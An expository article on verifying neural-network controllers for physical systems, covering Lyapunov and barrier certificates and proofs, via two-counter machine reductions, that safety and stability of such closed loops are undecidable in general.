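# Verifying learned controllers: what is undecidable, and how to judge a controller without a guarantee

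## Controllers, closed loops and what it means to verify them

A controller is a rule for choosing what to do to a system next, given its current state. Thermostats and autopilots are examples. Engineers usually derive such rules by hand from the physics, but they can also train a neural network for the job, typically by running it many times in a simulator and adjusting its weights towards the runs that score well. Verifying a controller means proving that the system it controls behaves as required from every allowed starting state, for as long as the system runs.

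*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that turned a real satellite in orbit. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the error in the satellite's orientation, its rotation rates and the speeds of its reaction wheels (spinning discs that turn the satellite the opposite way when they speed up). It returns three torque commands, one per wheel. The team trained the network entirely in simulation, uploaded it, and compared its manoeuvres with those of the satellite's ordinary controller. The evidence that it works is a set of successful runs. Whether stronger evidence was possible is a mathematical question that requires a few definitions.

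### The closed loop

The system under control is the plant. It is a rule $P$ that takes the current state $x$ and an action $u$ and gives the next state. The controller $N$ takes the state and gives the action. Plant and controller together form the closed loop, which Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write as

$$x_k = P(x_{k-1}, N(x_{k-1})).$$

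Let $C(x) = P(x, N(x))$ denote one trip round the loop. After $k$ trips from the starting state $x_0$, the system is at $C^k(x_0)$. A run from one starting state is called a rollout. If the controller also uses the previous reading, as the satellite's does, that reading counts as part of the state. Real plants also move between steps, but the theory for continuous time is much the same, with derivatives in place of differences.

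Checking the trained component $N$ alone is not enough, because the behaviour of the closed loop also depends on the plant. For example, consider a system whose state $x$ is a single number, with target 0 and controller $u = -0.5x$. If the plant's next state is $x + u$, each step halves the error. If the actuator is five times as strong, the next state is $x + 5u$, so each step multiplies the error by $-1.5$ and the system swings ever more widely about the target. The controller is the same in both cases, so no property of its inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

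The same thing happens at full size. The evaluation in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for questions about networks, used the prototype networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A typical property in that line of work is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property concerns a single pass through the network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks in a closed loop. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft carries out each command instantly, and the intruder flies straight. They still found near mid-air collisions. In one, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turns it back in.

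Checking the network alone can nonetheless be half of a proof. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) study a network that doses an antibiotic which damages the kidneys at high concentrations. A tool that checks only the network can't account for how the drug builds up and clears between doses. They therefore use a condition that a network verifier can check at a single dose, which is that the concentration already in the blood plus the peak the new dose adds must stay under the limit. The part that takes thought is a separate proof about the plant, which concerns pharmacology rather than networks. It shows, by induction over the doses, that any controller with this property keeps the modelled concentration under the limit forever.

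### Safety, reaching a goal, and stability

"Behaves as required" can mean several things, and they come apart.

A loop is safe if it never enters a set of unsafe states, meaning that $C^k(x_0)$ lies outside that set for every allowed start $x_0$ and every $k$. The reachability problem is to decide whether some allowed start leads to a given target set, so a loop is unsafe exactly when the answer for the unsafe set is yes. A loop reaches its goal if, from every allowed start, it eventually enters a goal set.

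Stability concerns an equilibrium, a state $x^*$ with $C(x^*) = x^*$. The equilibrium is stable if, for any distance, however small, rollouts that start close enough to it stay within that distance. It is asymptotically stable if rollouts that start close enough also converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium.

A loop that runs 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on converges to 0, but it is not safe if 2 is an unsafe state. The loop $C(x) = -x$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ if it starts there, but it does not converge unless it starts at 0. The halving loop never reaches exactly 0, but it eventually enters every interval around 0, which is why people usually state goals as sets rather than points.

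The properties also differ in whether a single rollout can refute them. One rollout that enters the unsafe set disproves safety. If there is no deadline for reaching the goal, a rollout that has not reached it after a thousand steps does not show that the controller fails, since it may arrive at step 1,001. For the same reason, a finite rollout cannot refute convergence.

### Certificates

No one can inspect infinitely many rollouts of infinite length, so verification usually relies on a certificate, a function of the state whose checkable properties imply the claim about all rollouts.

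For stability the certificate is a Lyapunov function. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, suggests thinking of it as stored energy that drains away as the system runs. Take a closed, bounded region $S$ around the equilibrium which the loop cannot leave, and suppose that $C$ is continuous. A continuous function $V$ is a Lyapunov function on $S$ if

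- $V(x^*) = 0$, and $V(x) > 0$ everywhere else in $S$;
- $V(C(x)) < V(x)$ everywhere in $S$ except at $x^*$.

Every rollout from $S$ then converges to $x^*$. A common choice for $S$ is the set where $V$ is at most some constant $c$, because a rollout that starts in this set stays in it if $V$ only decreases. Many authors require a definite rate of decrease, $V(C(x)) \le \rho V(x)$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition with $1 - \kappa$ in place of $\rho$.

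For safety the certificate is a barrier certificate. In the discrete-time form that Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use, it is a function $B$ such that

- $B(x) \ge 0$ at every allowed starting state;
- $B(x) < 0$ at every unsafe state;
- whenever $B(x) \ge 0$, also $B(C(x)) \ge 0$.

The proof that this suffices is one line of induction: $B$ starts out non-negative, no step can make it negative, and the unsafe states are all on the negative side. (Some authors flip the signs.)

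All these conditions concern one step of the loop, for all states in a region, which greatly simplifies the problem. But somebody has to find the function, and Abate describes constructing this certificate as the main practical difficulty.

### One example by hand

Return to the plant $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$ with the controller $u_k = -0.5x_k$. The controller is a neural network, if a very small one: two units that compute $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$, with output weights $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Substituting gives the closed loop

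$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5x_k = 0.5x_k.$$

Try $V(x) = x^2$. It is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere, and

$$V(x_{k+1}) = (0.5x_k)^2 = 0.25\,x_k^2 = 0.25\,V(x_k).$$

So $V$ falls to a quarter of its value at each step, giving $\rho = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 0.75$. From $x_0 = 8$ the states are 8, 4, 2, 1 and the values of $V$ are 64, 16, 4, 1. The calculation holds for every $x$, so it covers all rollouts. With the stronger actuator, the same $V$ grows by a factor of 2.25 per step.

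For safety, suppose the allowed starting states satisfy $|x| \le 2$ and the unsafe states satisfy $|x| \ge 3$. Then $B(x) = 4 - x^2$ works because it is non-negative on the starting states and at most $-5$ on the unsafe states, and halving $x$ never lowers it.

The function $V(x) = x^2/(1 + x^4)$ is a worse guess. It is also zero at 0 and positive elsewhere, but it rises from $4/17$ to $1/2$ when the state steps from 2 to 1, so it is not a Lyapunov function on any region that contains both states. The loop is as stable as before, so this failure shows only that the guess was bad. With forty variables instead of one, it is easy to mistake a bad guess for an unstable loop.

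### What no algorithm can do

Ideally, a program would take any plant and any controller and report whether the loop is safe. Such a program may not exist, and defining exactly what it would have to do helps show why.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a computer can follow. In *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) say that an algorithm solves a problem if it halts with the correct answer on every instance. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm solves it, and undecidable otherwise. For example, whether a square matrix of integers has an inverse is decidable, because an algorithm can compute the determinant and check whether it is zero.

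The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If a program $H$ could always decide this correctly, someone could use it to write another program, $D$. $D$ would take the text of any program and use $H$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. $D$ would then loop forever if the answer is yes and stop if it is no. When given its own text, $D$ would therefore halt if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

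We can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. If it never stops, we wait forever without learning that it never will. A class of questions is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every yes case in finite time but may run forever on a no case. If the no cases are also semi-decidable, the class is decidable, because we can run both procedures side by side until one of them stops.

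Closed loops have the same asymmetry. Given one starting state and exact arithmetic, anyone can step the loop forward and compare each state with the unsafe set. This check will eventually expose an unsafe loop, but it will run forever on a safe one. Schilling and Zimmermann note that plain enumeration no longer works when there are infinitely many starting states, so one has to push whole sets of states through the loop instead.

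One usually proves a new problem B undecidable by reduction, which means finding a mechanical procedure that turns each instance of a known undecidable problem A into an instance of B with the same answer. An algorithm for B would then give an algorithm for A, which cannot exist. Schilling and Zimmermann reduce the halting problem for a simple counting machine to the reachability problem for network-controlled loops.

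Undecidability is a property of a class of questions, not of any single question in it. The halving loop belongs to the class of all closed loops, yet a few lines of algebra settled the question for that loop.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs and returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". The network verifier that Li and colleagues apply to control problems computes guaranteed bounds on a condition over a box of states, splits the box where the bounds are too loose, and returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

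An "unknown" result often reflects the time limit more than the system. Cao and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of their method, in which a language model proposes certificates and other programs check them. Solvers quickly confirmed three of the four conditions on a proposed barrier. The fourth involved a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it reached its 30-second limit. That condition was true by a comfortable margin, and the language model later produced a proof of it that the proof checker Lean accepted.

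What "refuted" means also depends on what the verifier was checking. A rollout that enters the unsafe set refutes safety. A state at which $V$ fails to decrease only rules out that $V$, as with the bad guess above, and the loop may still be stable. Cao and colleagues obtained a verified certificate for 81 of their 105 test problems, but the other 24 systems may also be well behaved.

A verifier is sound if every case it reports as "safe" is safe. It is complete if it confirms every safe case in its class. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses these definitions, but the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) has a stricter definition of completeness, under which a method must never return "unknown". Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "safe" is complete in the first sense.

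A verifier can be both sound and complete for a single pass through a network built from units like the two above, with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, though it may take an enormous amount of time. When a network verifier is described as "complete", the word usually refers to this single-pass problem. No verifier can be both sound and complete for closed loops in general. Each loop in Schilling and Zimmermann's construction has one starting state, so stepping it forward eventually detects that it is unsafe if it is. A sound and complete verifier would eventually confirm that a loop is safe if it is. Running the two in parallel would decide the reachability problem, which is impossible. Every sound verifier for this class therefore fails to confirm some safe loops, however long it runs.

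Soundness also applies only to the mathematical model given to the verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that a deployed network's arithmetic can differ enough from the full-precision version to invalidate a sound verifier's guarantee. A plant model can be wrong in more ways than the arithmetic can.

Someone with a trained controller and no certificate thus faces three questions. Which properties of closed loops are undecidable in general, and for which kinds of plant and controller are they decidable? If training minimises a loss that measures how badly a candidate violates the certificate conditions, what can we conclude about the closed loop when the loss reaches zero or gets stuck above it? How much can rollouts establish when no proof is available?

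## Why no algorithm can decide safety for every closed loop

Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is undecidable for network-controlled loops by turning an arbitrary program for a very simple computer into a ReLU network, whose hidden units each compute $\max(0, \cdot)$ of a weighted sum of their inputs. Each pass through the closed loop then executes one line of the program. If the program's last line is marked unsafe, the loop is safe exactly when the program runs forever. A general safety checker could therefore decide whether any such program halts, which no algorithm can do.

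### Two-counter machines

The simple computer is a two-counter machine. It has two counters, $c_0$ and $c_1$, each of which holds a whole number from 0 upwards with no limit, and a program whose lines have the numbers $0$ to $k-1$. Each line is one of the following:

- INC($i$): add 1 to counter $i$ and go to the next line.
- DEC($i$): subtract 1 from counter $i$, unless it is already 0, and go to the next line.
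- JZ($i$, $l'$): if counter $i$ is 0, jump to line $l'$; otherwise go to the next line.
- STOP: halt. Only the last line, $k-1$, is a STOP.

The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at 0. A configuration is the triple $(p, c_0, c_1)$, where the program counter $p$ is the number of the line the machine will execute next, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the counter values. The configuration completely describes the machine at any moment.

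These simple instructions can be combined to do arithmetic. *Reachability analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Mitra, gives a seven-line program in a nearly identical language that multiplies 2 by 3. The program sets one counter to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to the other and subtracts 1 from the first until the first reaches 0. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts.

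This is because two counters can imitate any computer. One counter can store several numbers as exponents. For example, the value $2^a 3^b 5^c$ stores $a$, $b$ and $c$. Adding 1 to $a$ means doubling the counter, which a short loop does by repeatedly subtracting 1 from this counter and adding 2 to the other until the first is empty. Testing whether $a$ is 0 means testing whether the counter is odd. The contents of a computer's memory are large numbers, so this is enough, although it is extremely slow. Starting with empty counters is no restriction, because a program can begin with INC lines that load its input.

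### Building the controller

The state of the plant is the configuration itself, $x = (p, c_0, c_1)$. The plant takes the controller's output as its next state, $P(x, u) = u$, so the controller must compute each configuration from the one before it.

A program executes one line at a time, whereas a network evaluates all its units on every pass. The network therefore needs, for each line $l$, a signal that is 1 when $p = l$ and 0 when $p$ is any other line number. The function

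$$a_l = \max(0,\ 1 - |p - l|)$$

has this property. It contains an absolute value, but three ReLU units in succession compute it:

$$u = \max(0,\ p - l + 1), \qquad v = \max(0,\ u - 1), \qquad a_l = \max(0,\ u - 2v).$$

For line 3, for example, $p = 2$ gives $u = 0$ and $a_3 = 0$. With $p = 3$, $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so $a_3 = 1$. With $p = 4$, $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, so $a_3 = 0$. When $p$ is larger, $u - 2v$ is negative, so the last unit outputs 0.

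Each line of the program then gets a small subnetwork, or gadget, that takes the configuration and the signal $a_l$ and returns a new configuration. The gadgets for counter 0 are as follows, and those for counter 1 are the same with the counters swapped.

**INC(0)** adds the signal to the counter and to the program counter:

$$c_0' = c_0 + a_l, \qquad p' = p + a_l.$$

**DEC(0)** subtracts it from the counter instead. The ReLU supplies the rule that a counter at 0 stays there:

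$$c_0' = \max(0,\ c_0 - a_l), \qquad p' = p + a_l.$$

**JZ(0, $l'$)** leaves the counters alone, but it has to combine two conditions, namely that line $l$ is current and that the counter is 0. The unit $\max(0, 1 - c_0)$ is 1 if the counter is 0 and 0 if it is any larger whole number. Then

$$z_l = \max(0,\ a_l + \max(0,\ 1 - c_0) - 1)$$

is 1 only if both conditions hold, and the gadget outputs

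$$p' = p + a_l + (l' - l - 1)\, z_l.$$

When $p = l$, this gives $l + 1 + (l' - l - 1) = l'$, which is the jump, if the counter is 0, and $l + 1$ if the counter is positive.

All three types of gadget return the configuration unchanged when $a_l = 0$. The network applies $k - 1$ gadgets in parallel to the same input, one for each line except STOP, and the output layer adds their results. Only the current line's gadget changes the configuration, so the sum is $k - 1$ copies of the input plus that change. The output layer also subtracts $k - 2$ copies of the input, which leaves the next configuration. On the STOP line every signal is 0, so the network returns its input and the loop's configuration stays the same.

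The weights and the entries of the starting state $(0, 0, 0)$ are all whole numbers, so the state's entries are always whole numbers and the signals are always exactly 0 or 1. By induction, the state after $t$ trips round the loop is the machine's configuration after $t$ steps. Let the target set be the states with $p = k - 1$. The loop reaches this set if and only if the program halts.

An algorithm can translate each program into its network, so the halting problem for two-counter machines reduces to reachability. Therefore, no algorithm can decide reachability for every loop with a ReLU controller. The same is true of safety, because the target set can be an unsafe set.

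### A program worked through

Take this program of six lines:

```
0  INC(0)
1  INC(0)
2  DEC(0)
3  JZ(0,5)
4  JZ(1,2)
5  STOP
```

It raises counter 0 to 2 and then counts it down. Counter 1 never changes, so the test on line 4 always succeeds, which makes the line an unconditional jump back to line 2.

There are five gadgets. After the surplus copies cancel, the whole controller computes

$$p' = p + a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + z_3 - 3z_4,$$
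$$c_0' = a_0 + a_1 + \max(0,\ c_0 - a_2), \qquad c_1' = c_1,$$

where $z_3$ tests counter 0 and $z_4$ tests counter 1. The coefficients of $z_3$ and $z_4$ come from the jump formula: $5 - 3 - 1 = 1$ and $2 - 4 - 1 = -3$.

The second column of the table shows the run of this loop. The last column shows what happens if line 2 is INC(0) instead of DEC(0).

| Trips | State $(p, c_0, c_1)$ | Next instruction in the original program | State if line 2 is INC(0) |
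|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | INC(0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | INC(0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0) | DEC(0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0) | JZ(0,5): $c_0 = 1$, no jump | (3, 3, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 1, 0) | JZ(1,2): $c_1 = 0$, jump to 2 | (4, 3, 0) |
| 5 | (2, 1, 0) | DEC(0) | (2, 3, 0) |
| 6 | (3, 0, 0) | JZ(0,5): $c_0 = 0$, jump to 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| 7 | (5, 0, 0) | STOP | (4, 4, 0) |

Only the two jumps need arithmetic to check. At $(4, 1, 0)$ the signal $a_4$ is 1 and the other signals are 0. Counter 1 is 0, so $z_4 = \max(0, 1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, and $p' = 4 + 1 - 3 = 2$. At $(3, 0, 0)$ both $a_3$ and $z_3$ are 1, and $p' = 3 + 1 + 1 = 5$. So the original loop reaches the stop line on its seventh trip.

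The modified loop never reaches it, because counter 0 grows by 1 every three trips and so the counter is never empty at line 3. The change flips the sign of one weight in the network, replacing $\max(0, c_0 - a_2)$ with $\max(0, c_0 + a_2)$. On configurations of the machine, the two controllers' outputs differ only when $p = 2$, and then only in the new value of $c_0$, by at most 2. This small difference is enough to make the modified loop safe forever when the original is unsafe.

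In an example this small, anyone can see what the sign change does, but inspecting the weights won't always reveal it. Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that no general method can tell from a program's text whether it halts, because the problem is undecidable. The translation of programs into networks extends this result to weights.

### Restrictions that do not help

Only the network's width grows with the length of the program. The controller always has three inputs and three outputs, and Schilling and Zimmermann's construction needs six hidden layers. Reachability therefore stays undecidable even when a system combines whole-number weights, three state variables, six hidden layers, a single starting state, and a target set that only requires one output to equal a given number.

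One hidden layer is also enough if the number of state variables may grow. The construction places the six hidden layers side by side in one wide layer, and the loop carries the intermediate results from one part to the next. On the first trip around the loop, the part that used to be layer 1 computes its results, on the second trip the part that used to be layer 2 uses them, and so on. A single pass through the old network now takes seven trips through the new one. The extra state variables hold the intermediate results, which could land in the target set by accident. To prevent this, seven further variables pass a single 1 around in a ring, and the new target set also requires the 1 to be in the right place.

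Undecidability does not depend on counters that can grow without limit. The problem remains undecidable when the state stays within a range, as the angle of a joint or the charge of a battery does. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove undecidability for ReLU networks that map the cube $[0,1]^4$ to itself and have at most four units in any layer. They store the memory in the digits of a number instead of its size, encoding a string of bits as a fraction in base 4 with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. Fractions whose first digit is 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it could not tell two touching intervals apart, but the gap between these two lets it read the first digit.

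Verification usually covers a whole box of starting states, but almost every point in a box has some digits other than 1 and 3. Such a point doesn't encode anything, and it might drift into the target set and invalidate the reduction. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth coordinate to prevent this. It starts at 0, rises when the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never comes back down, so the target set can require it to be 0. The result holds even when both the starting set and the target set are boxes.

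Repetition makes the problem undecidable. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, study a single pass through a ReLU network that also has width 4, and ask whether some input between 0 and 1 produces a specified output. That question is NP-complete, which means that an algorithm can always answer it and a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method is fast in every case. When the network runs in a loop, an algorithm can still decide safety up to a fixed time limit, but no algorithm can decide it in every case without one.

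### Earlier proofs, and plants that need no controller

If the plant only copies the controller's outputs back to its inputs, the closed loop is a recurrent network. Undecidability results for recurrent networks are much older than the 2024 theorem, and Schilling and Zimmermann themselves describe the value of their encoding as mainly pedagogical.

*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) used units that clip their input to the range from 0 to 1. It stored a counter with value $s$ as the binary fraction $0.11\ldots1$ with $s$ ones, so that 1, 2 and 3 become 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Adding 1 to the counter takes $q$ to $q/2 + 1/2$, and subtracting 1 takes $q$ to $2q - 1$. Both are weighted sums, which is what a unit computes. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a given unit in such a network ever reaches the value 1. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*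 (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) showed that 1,058 units suffice for a universal network, which can run any program given to it as input. The base-4 fractions with digits 1 and 3 come from this line of work.

They also found it odd that the problem is undecidable for clipped units, which are a cross between binary and linear units. If every unit outputs only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states, so one can run it until a state repeats and read off the answer. If every unit is purely linear, the problem also appeared to them to be decidable.

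Hyötyniemi (1996) took the step to ReLU in *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, calling the function a "cut". This network has one unit for each variable and at least one for each program line, and a single 1 moves between the line units to mark the current line. The later construction needs only three state variables because it replaces the line units with one number, the program counter.

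In all of these proofs the network does the computing, but a fairly simple plant can do it without any controller. Simplifying the controller therefore does not always make safety decidable.

Engineers often model systems that combine switches with continuous quantities as hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes, real-valued variables that change at some rate in each mode, and jumps between modes that depend on the variables and may reset them. If every variable is a clock that always runs at rate 1, the model is a timed automaton, and reachability is decidable. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes reachability undecidable.

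They too simulate a two-counter machine. A clock reading of $2^{1-n}$ represents a counter value of $n$, so the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become readings of 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Every clock restarts from 0 when it reaches 4, so it returns to the same reading after each round of 4 time units. An extra clock keeps track of the rounds.

To subtract 1 from a counter, the automaton has to double the reading on that counter's clock. Suppose the counter is at 2, so its clock reads 0.5 at the start of a round.

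1. In the first round, the stopwatch resets to 0 at the moment when the clock restarts. From then on they run together, and at the end of the round both read 0.5.
2. In the second round, the stopwatch pauses at 0.5 until the clock reaches 4, which takes 3.5 units. It then runs for the remaining 0.5 units and ends at 1.
3. In the third round, the clock copies the stopwatch in the same way. It now reads 1, which stands for a counter value of 1.

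Adding 1 means halving a reading, which the automaton does by guessing. It sets a spare clock to an arbitrary value, doubles that value as above, and continues only if the result equals the original reading. One correct guess is enough, because a hybrid automaton may have several possible next moves, and the target is reachable if any sequence of moves leads to it.

Safety is undecidable if the controller can be any ReLU network, even with a trivial plant, or if the plant can be any timed automaton with a stopwatch, even with no controller. Any restriction that restores decidability therefore has to limit what the controller and plant can do together.

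### Finding a violation and confirming safety

Simulating an unsafe loop from its single starting state eventually exposes the violation, as long as the arithmetic is exact. The arithmetic can be exact if the starting state and the ReLU network's weights are rational and the plant copies its input. Simulation finds the violation in the program above after seven trips, but it runs forever on the version with the flipped sign.

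No computable rule can give, for each loop, a number of trips after which a first violation can no longer occur. If one existed, we could simulate that many trips and declare the loop safe if no violation had occurred, which would decide the undecidable reachability problem. For any computable limit on the number of trips, some unsafe loops have their first violation after the limit, including loops with three state variables and a plant that copies.

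When the loop can start from a range of states, the simulation has to track sets of states, and for many plants it can do so exactly. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does too, a computer can compute exactly which states are reachable after one trip around the loop, after two, and so on, and check each set for overlap with the unsafe states. Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general version, in which finite automata read the state variables digit by digit. It covers plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, a type of model that can describe adaptive cruise control. Tracking sets in this way also eventually finds any violation.

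The procedure can occasionally confirm safety too. As Henzinger and colleagues describe it for hybrid automata, it stops when it reaches the target or when a further step adds no new states. In the second case, it has found the complete reachable set. If the target is unreachable and the set keeps growing, the procedure never stops. This happens with the flipped-sign loop, because its counter takes a new value every three trips. That loop is easy to prove safe by other means, so failure to terminate does not suggest that a loop is dangerous or even difficult to verify.

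Current tools give up some precision for speed. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, enclose the reachable states in boxes, which may also contain states that the loop never visits. If the boxes for the next step lie inside those for the current one, and no box so far has touched the unsafe set, the controller is safe for all time. If a box touches the unsafe set, either a real trajectory reaches that set or the box is too big. Kresse and colleagues note that this ambiguity is not specific to their definition, citing Henzinger and colleagues' result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems. Smaller boxes will prove some of these controllers safe, but no scheme for refining the boxes can eventually confirm every safe loop.

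### What "for every closed loop" means

By the theorem, no single algorithm gives the right answer for every closed loop. For any particular loop, some algorithm does give the right answer, because either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that there is a loop for which every algorithm fails. But knowing which of the two programs is correct requires a proof about the loop in question.

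Such proofs can be short. For the program with INC(0) on line 2, consider the set that consists of

- the states $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, and
- all states $(p, c, 0)$ where $p$ is 2, 3 or 4 and $c$ is a whole number that is at least 2.

The loop starts in this set at $(0, 0, 0)$, then goes to $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 0)$. After that, line 2 raises $c$, line 3 does not jump because $c$ is not 0, and line 4 returns to line 2. So the loop never leaves the set, and it never reaches the stop line because the set contains no state with $p = 5$. The corresponding barrier certificate is the function $B$ that equals 1 on this set and $-1$ everywhere else.

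In this sense, every safe loop has a barrier certificate. If $B$ is 1 on the states that the loop can reach and $-1$ on all others, the three conditions hold. This certificate is useful in practice only if someone can describe the reachable states well enough to check the conditions without already knowing that the loop is safe.

Proving that a particular loop is safe can be arbitrarily hard. A two-counter program can go through all positive whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all exponents $n \ge 3$, and stop if it finds $a^n + b^n = c^n$. The corresponding loop has three state variables and a plant that copies its input. The loop is safe because the program never stops, but that follows from Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

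The theorem implies that, for any set of true axioms a computer can list, some safe loops cannot be proved safe. A computer could go through all the proofs from those axioms one by one. If every safe loop had a proof, this search would eventually confirm every safe loop, which is impossible. With other axioms, some of these loops may be provably safe, but other safe loops will still have no proof.

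Safety can be undecidable even for a single fixed controller. Bournez and colleagues point out that applying their construction to a universal program gives one fixed network that can run every other program, depending on its starting state. For that network, with a plant that copies, no algorithm can decide for every rational starting state whether the loop reaches the stop line. So even complete knowledge of the controller and the plant does not always make a general method possible, though many individual starting states may be easy to decide.

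The loops in these proofs, however, were built to execute counter programs. Controllers for practical tasks, such as controlling a satellite, are not trained to do this, and the theorem does not show that they are among the hard cases. Safety may still be decidable for loops that share some further structure. Certifying one particular controller from a given set of starting states also requires only one proof, which the theorem does not rule out.

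## Why stability cannot be decided in general either

The undecidability of safety does not by itself make stability undecidable. The loops that execute counter programs cannot be used to prove that stability is undecidable, because none of them is stable in the required sense, whether or not its program halts. On the stop line the network returns its input, so every state $(k-1, c_0, c_1)$ is an equilibrium, and a rollout that starts at one never converges to another.

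The property in question is usually global asymptotic stability, which means that the equilibrium is stable and every rollout in the state space converges to it. A single rollout cannot establish this. The state may still move away after a million steps, however close to the target it has come, and a rollout from a neighbouring start may behave differently. Even convergence of every rollout is not enough. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, give the example of a map on the interval from 0 to 1 that doubles $x$ if $x \le 1/2$ and sends it to 0 otherwise. Every rollout ends at 0, but one that starts at 0.001 first climbs to 0.512. Rollouts from positive starts even closer to 0 also climb past 1/2, so 0 is not a stable equilibrium.

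A reduction to stability therefore has to account for every starting state. If the program halts, every rollout must converge, including rollouts that start from configurations the program never visits or from states that do not encode a configuration.

### Machines that halt from everywhere

The corresponding question about machines is whether a given machine halts from every configuration, a property called mortality. A machine can halt from its usual starting configuration without being mortal, because its program may contain an endless loop that it never reaches from that start. Hooper proved that no algorithm can decide mortality for Turing machines, which are simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape.

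Blondel and colleagues give an easier proof for counter machines. From a machine $M$ and a starting configuration, they build a machine $M'$ that runs $M$ again and again with a growing budget of steps:

1. $M'$ loads the starting configuration of $M$ and sets the budget.
2. It executes $M$ one step at a time and subtracts 1 from the budget at each step.
3. If $M$ halts, so does $M'$. If the budget runs out first, $M'$ doubles it and returns to step 1.

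Suppose $M$ halts after $k$ steps. Then $M'$ halts from every configuration, because a meaningless configuration can run only until its budget runs out and the restart erases it, and after enough restarts the budget exceeds $k$. If $M$ never halts, $M'$ runs forever when started from step 1. So $M'$ is mortal exactly when $M$ halts.

To turn such a machine into a dynamical system, Blondel and colleagues assign a configuration to every point of a region in the plane. They use the same fractions as Siegelmann and Sontag's encoding of counters, but each counter value now covers an interval. The interval from 0 to 1/2 stands for 0, 1/2 to 3/4 for 1, 3/4 to 7/8 for 2, and so on. The map sends all points that encode the halting configuration to the origin, so every rollout reaches the origin if and only if the machine is mortal.

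Global asymptotic stability is provably undecidable for piecewise-affine maps with two state variables. A piecewise-affine map divides the state space into finitely many regions with flat borders and applies a linear rule plus a constant in each. The proof uses maps that jump at the borders, so it does not cover a ReLU controller with a continuous plant, which cannot produce a jump.

### Clipped linear systems

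A saturated linear system is continuous and has a very simple form,

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{sat}(Ax_k),$$

where $A$ is a square matrix of rational numbers and $\mathrm{sat}$ clips each entry to the range from $-1$ to $1$. Eduardo Sontag conjectured that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for this class. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved it. In their theorem the number of state variables may vary. They also proved undecidability for continuous piecewise-affine maps with exactly three state variables.

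Both proofs reduce from Hooper's mortality problem. Two coordinates encode the Turing machine's tape as digits, with gaps between the valid ranges, as in the base-4 encoding above. A further quantity $e$, an error signal, is 0 if the two coordinates lie in a region that encodes a running configuration, and positive if the machine has halted or the point falls in a gap.

The last ingredient is a switch $z$, which stays at 1 only as long as $e$ is 0. Its update uses the function

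$$h(z) = \mathrm{sat}(2\,\mathrm{sat}(z) - \mathrm{sat}(2z)),$$

which is 0 for $z$ between 0 and 1/2 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at $z = 1$. Any value below 1 therefore shrinks to 0 within finitely many steps. If $e$ is 0.2 once and 0 from then on, $z$ runs through 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Once $z$ is 0, the next step sets all the other variables to 0 too, and the system stays at the origin.

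A rollout avoids this only if $z$ starts at 1 or above (or, symmetrically, at $-1$ or below) and $e$ is 0 forever, which means it follows a run of the machine that never halts. So all rollouts reach the origin exactly when the machine is mortal. The whole map is a chain of clipped linear steps, and placing these steps side by side in one larger state vector turns it into a single saturated linear system, much as with the one-hidden-layer networks above.

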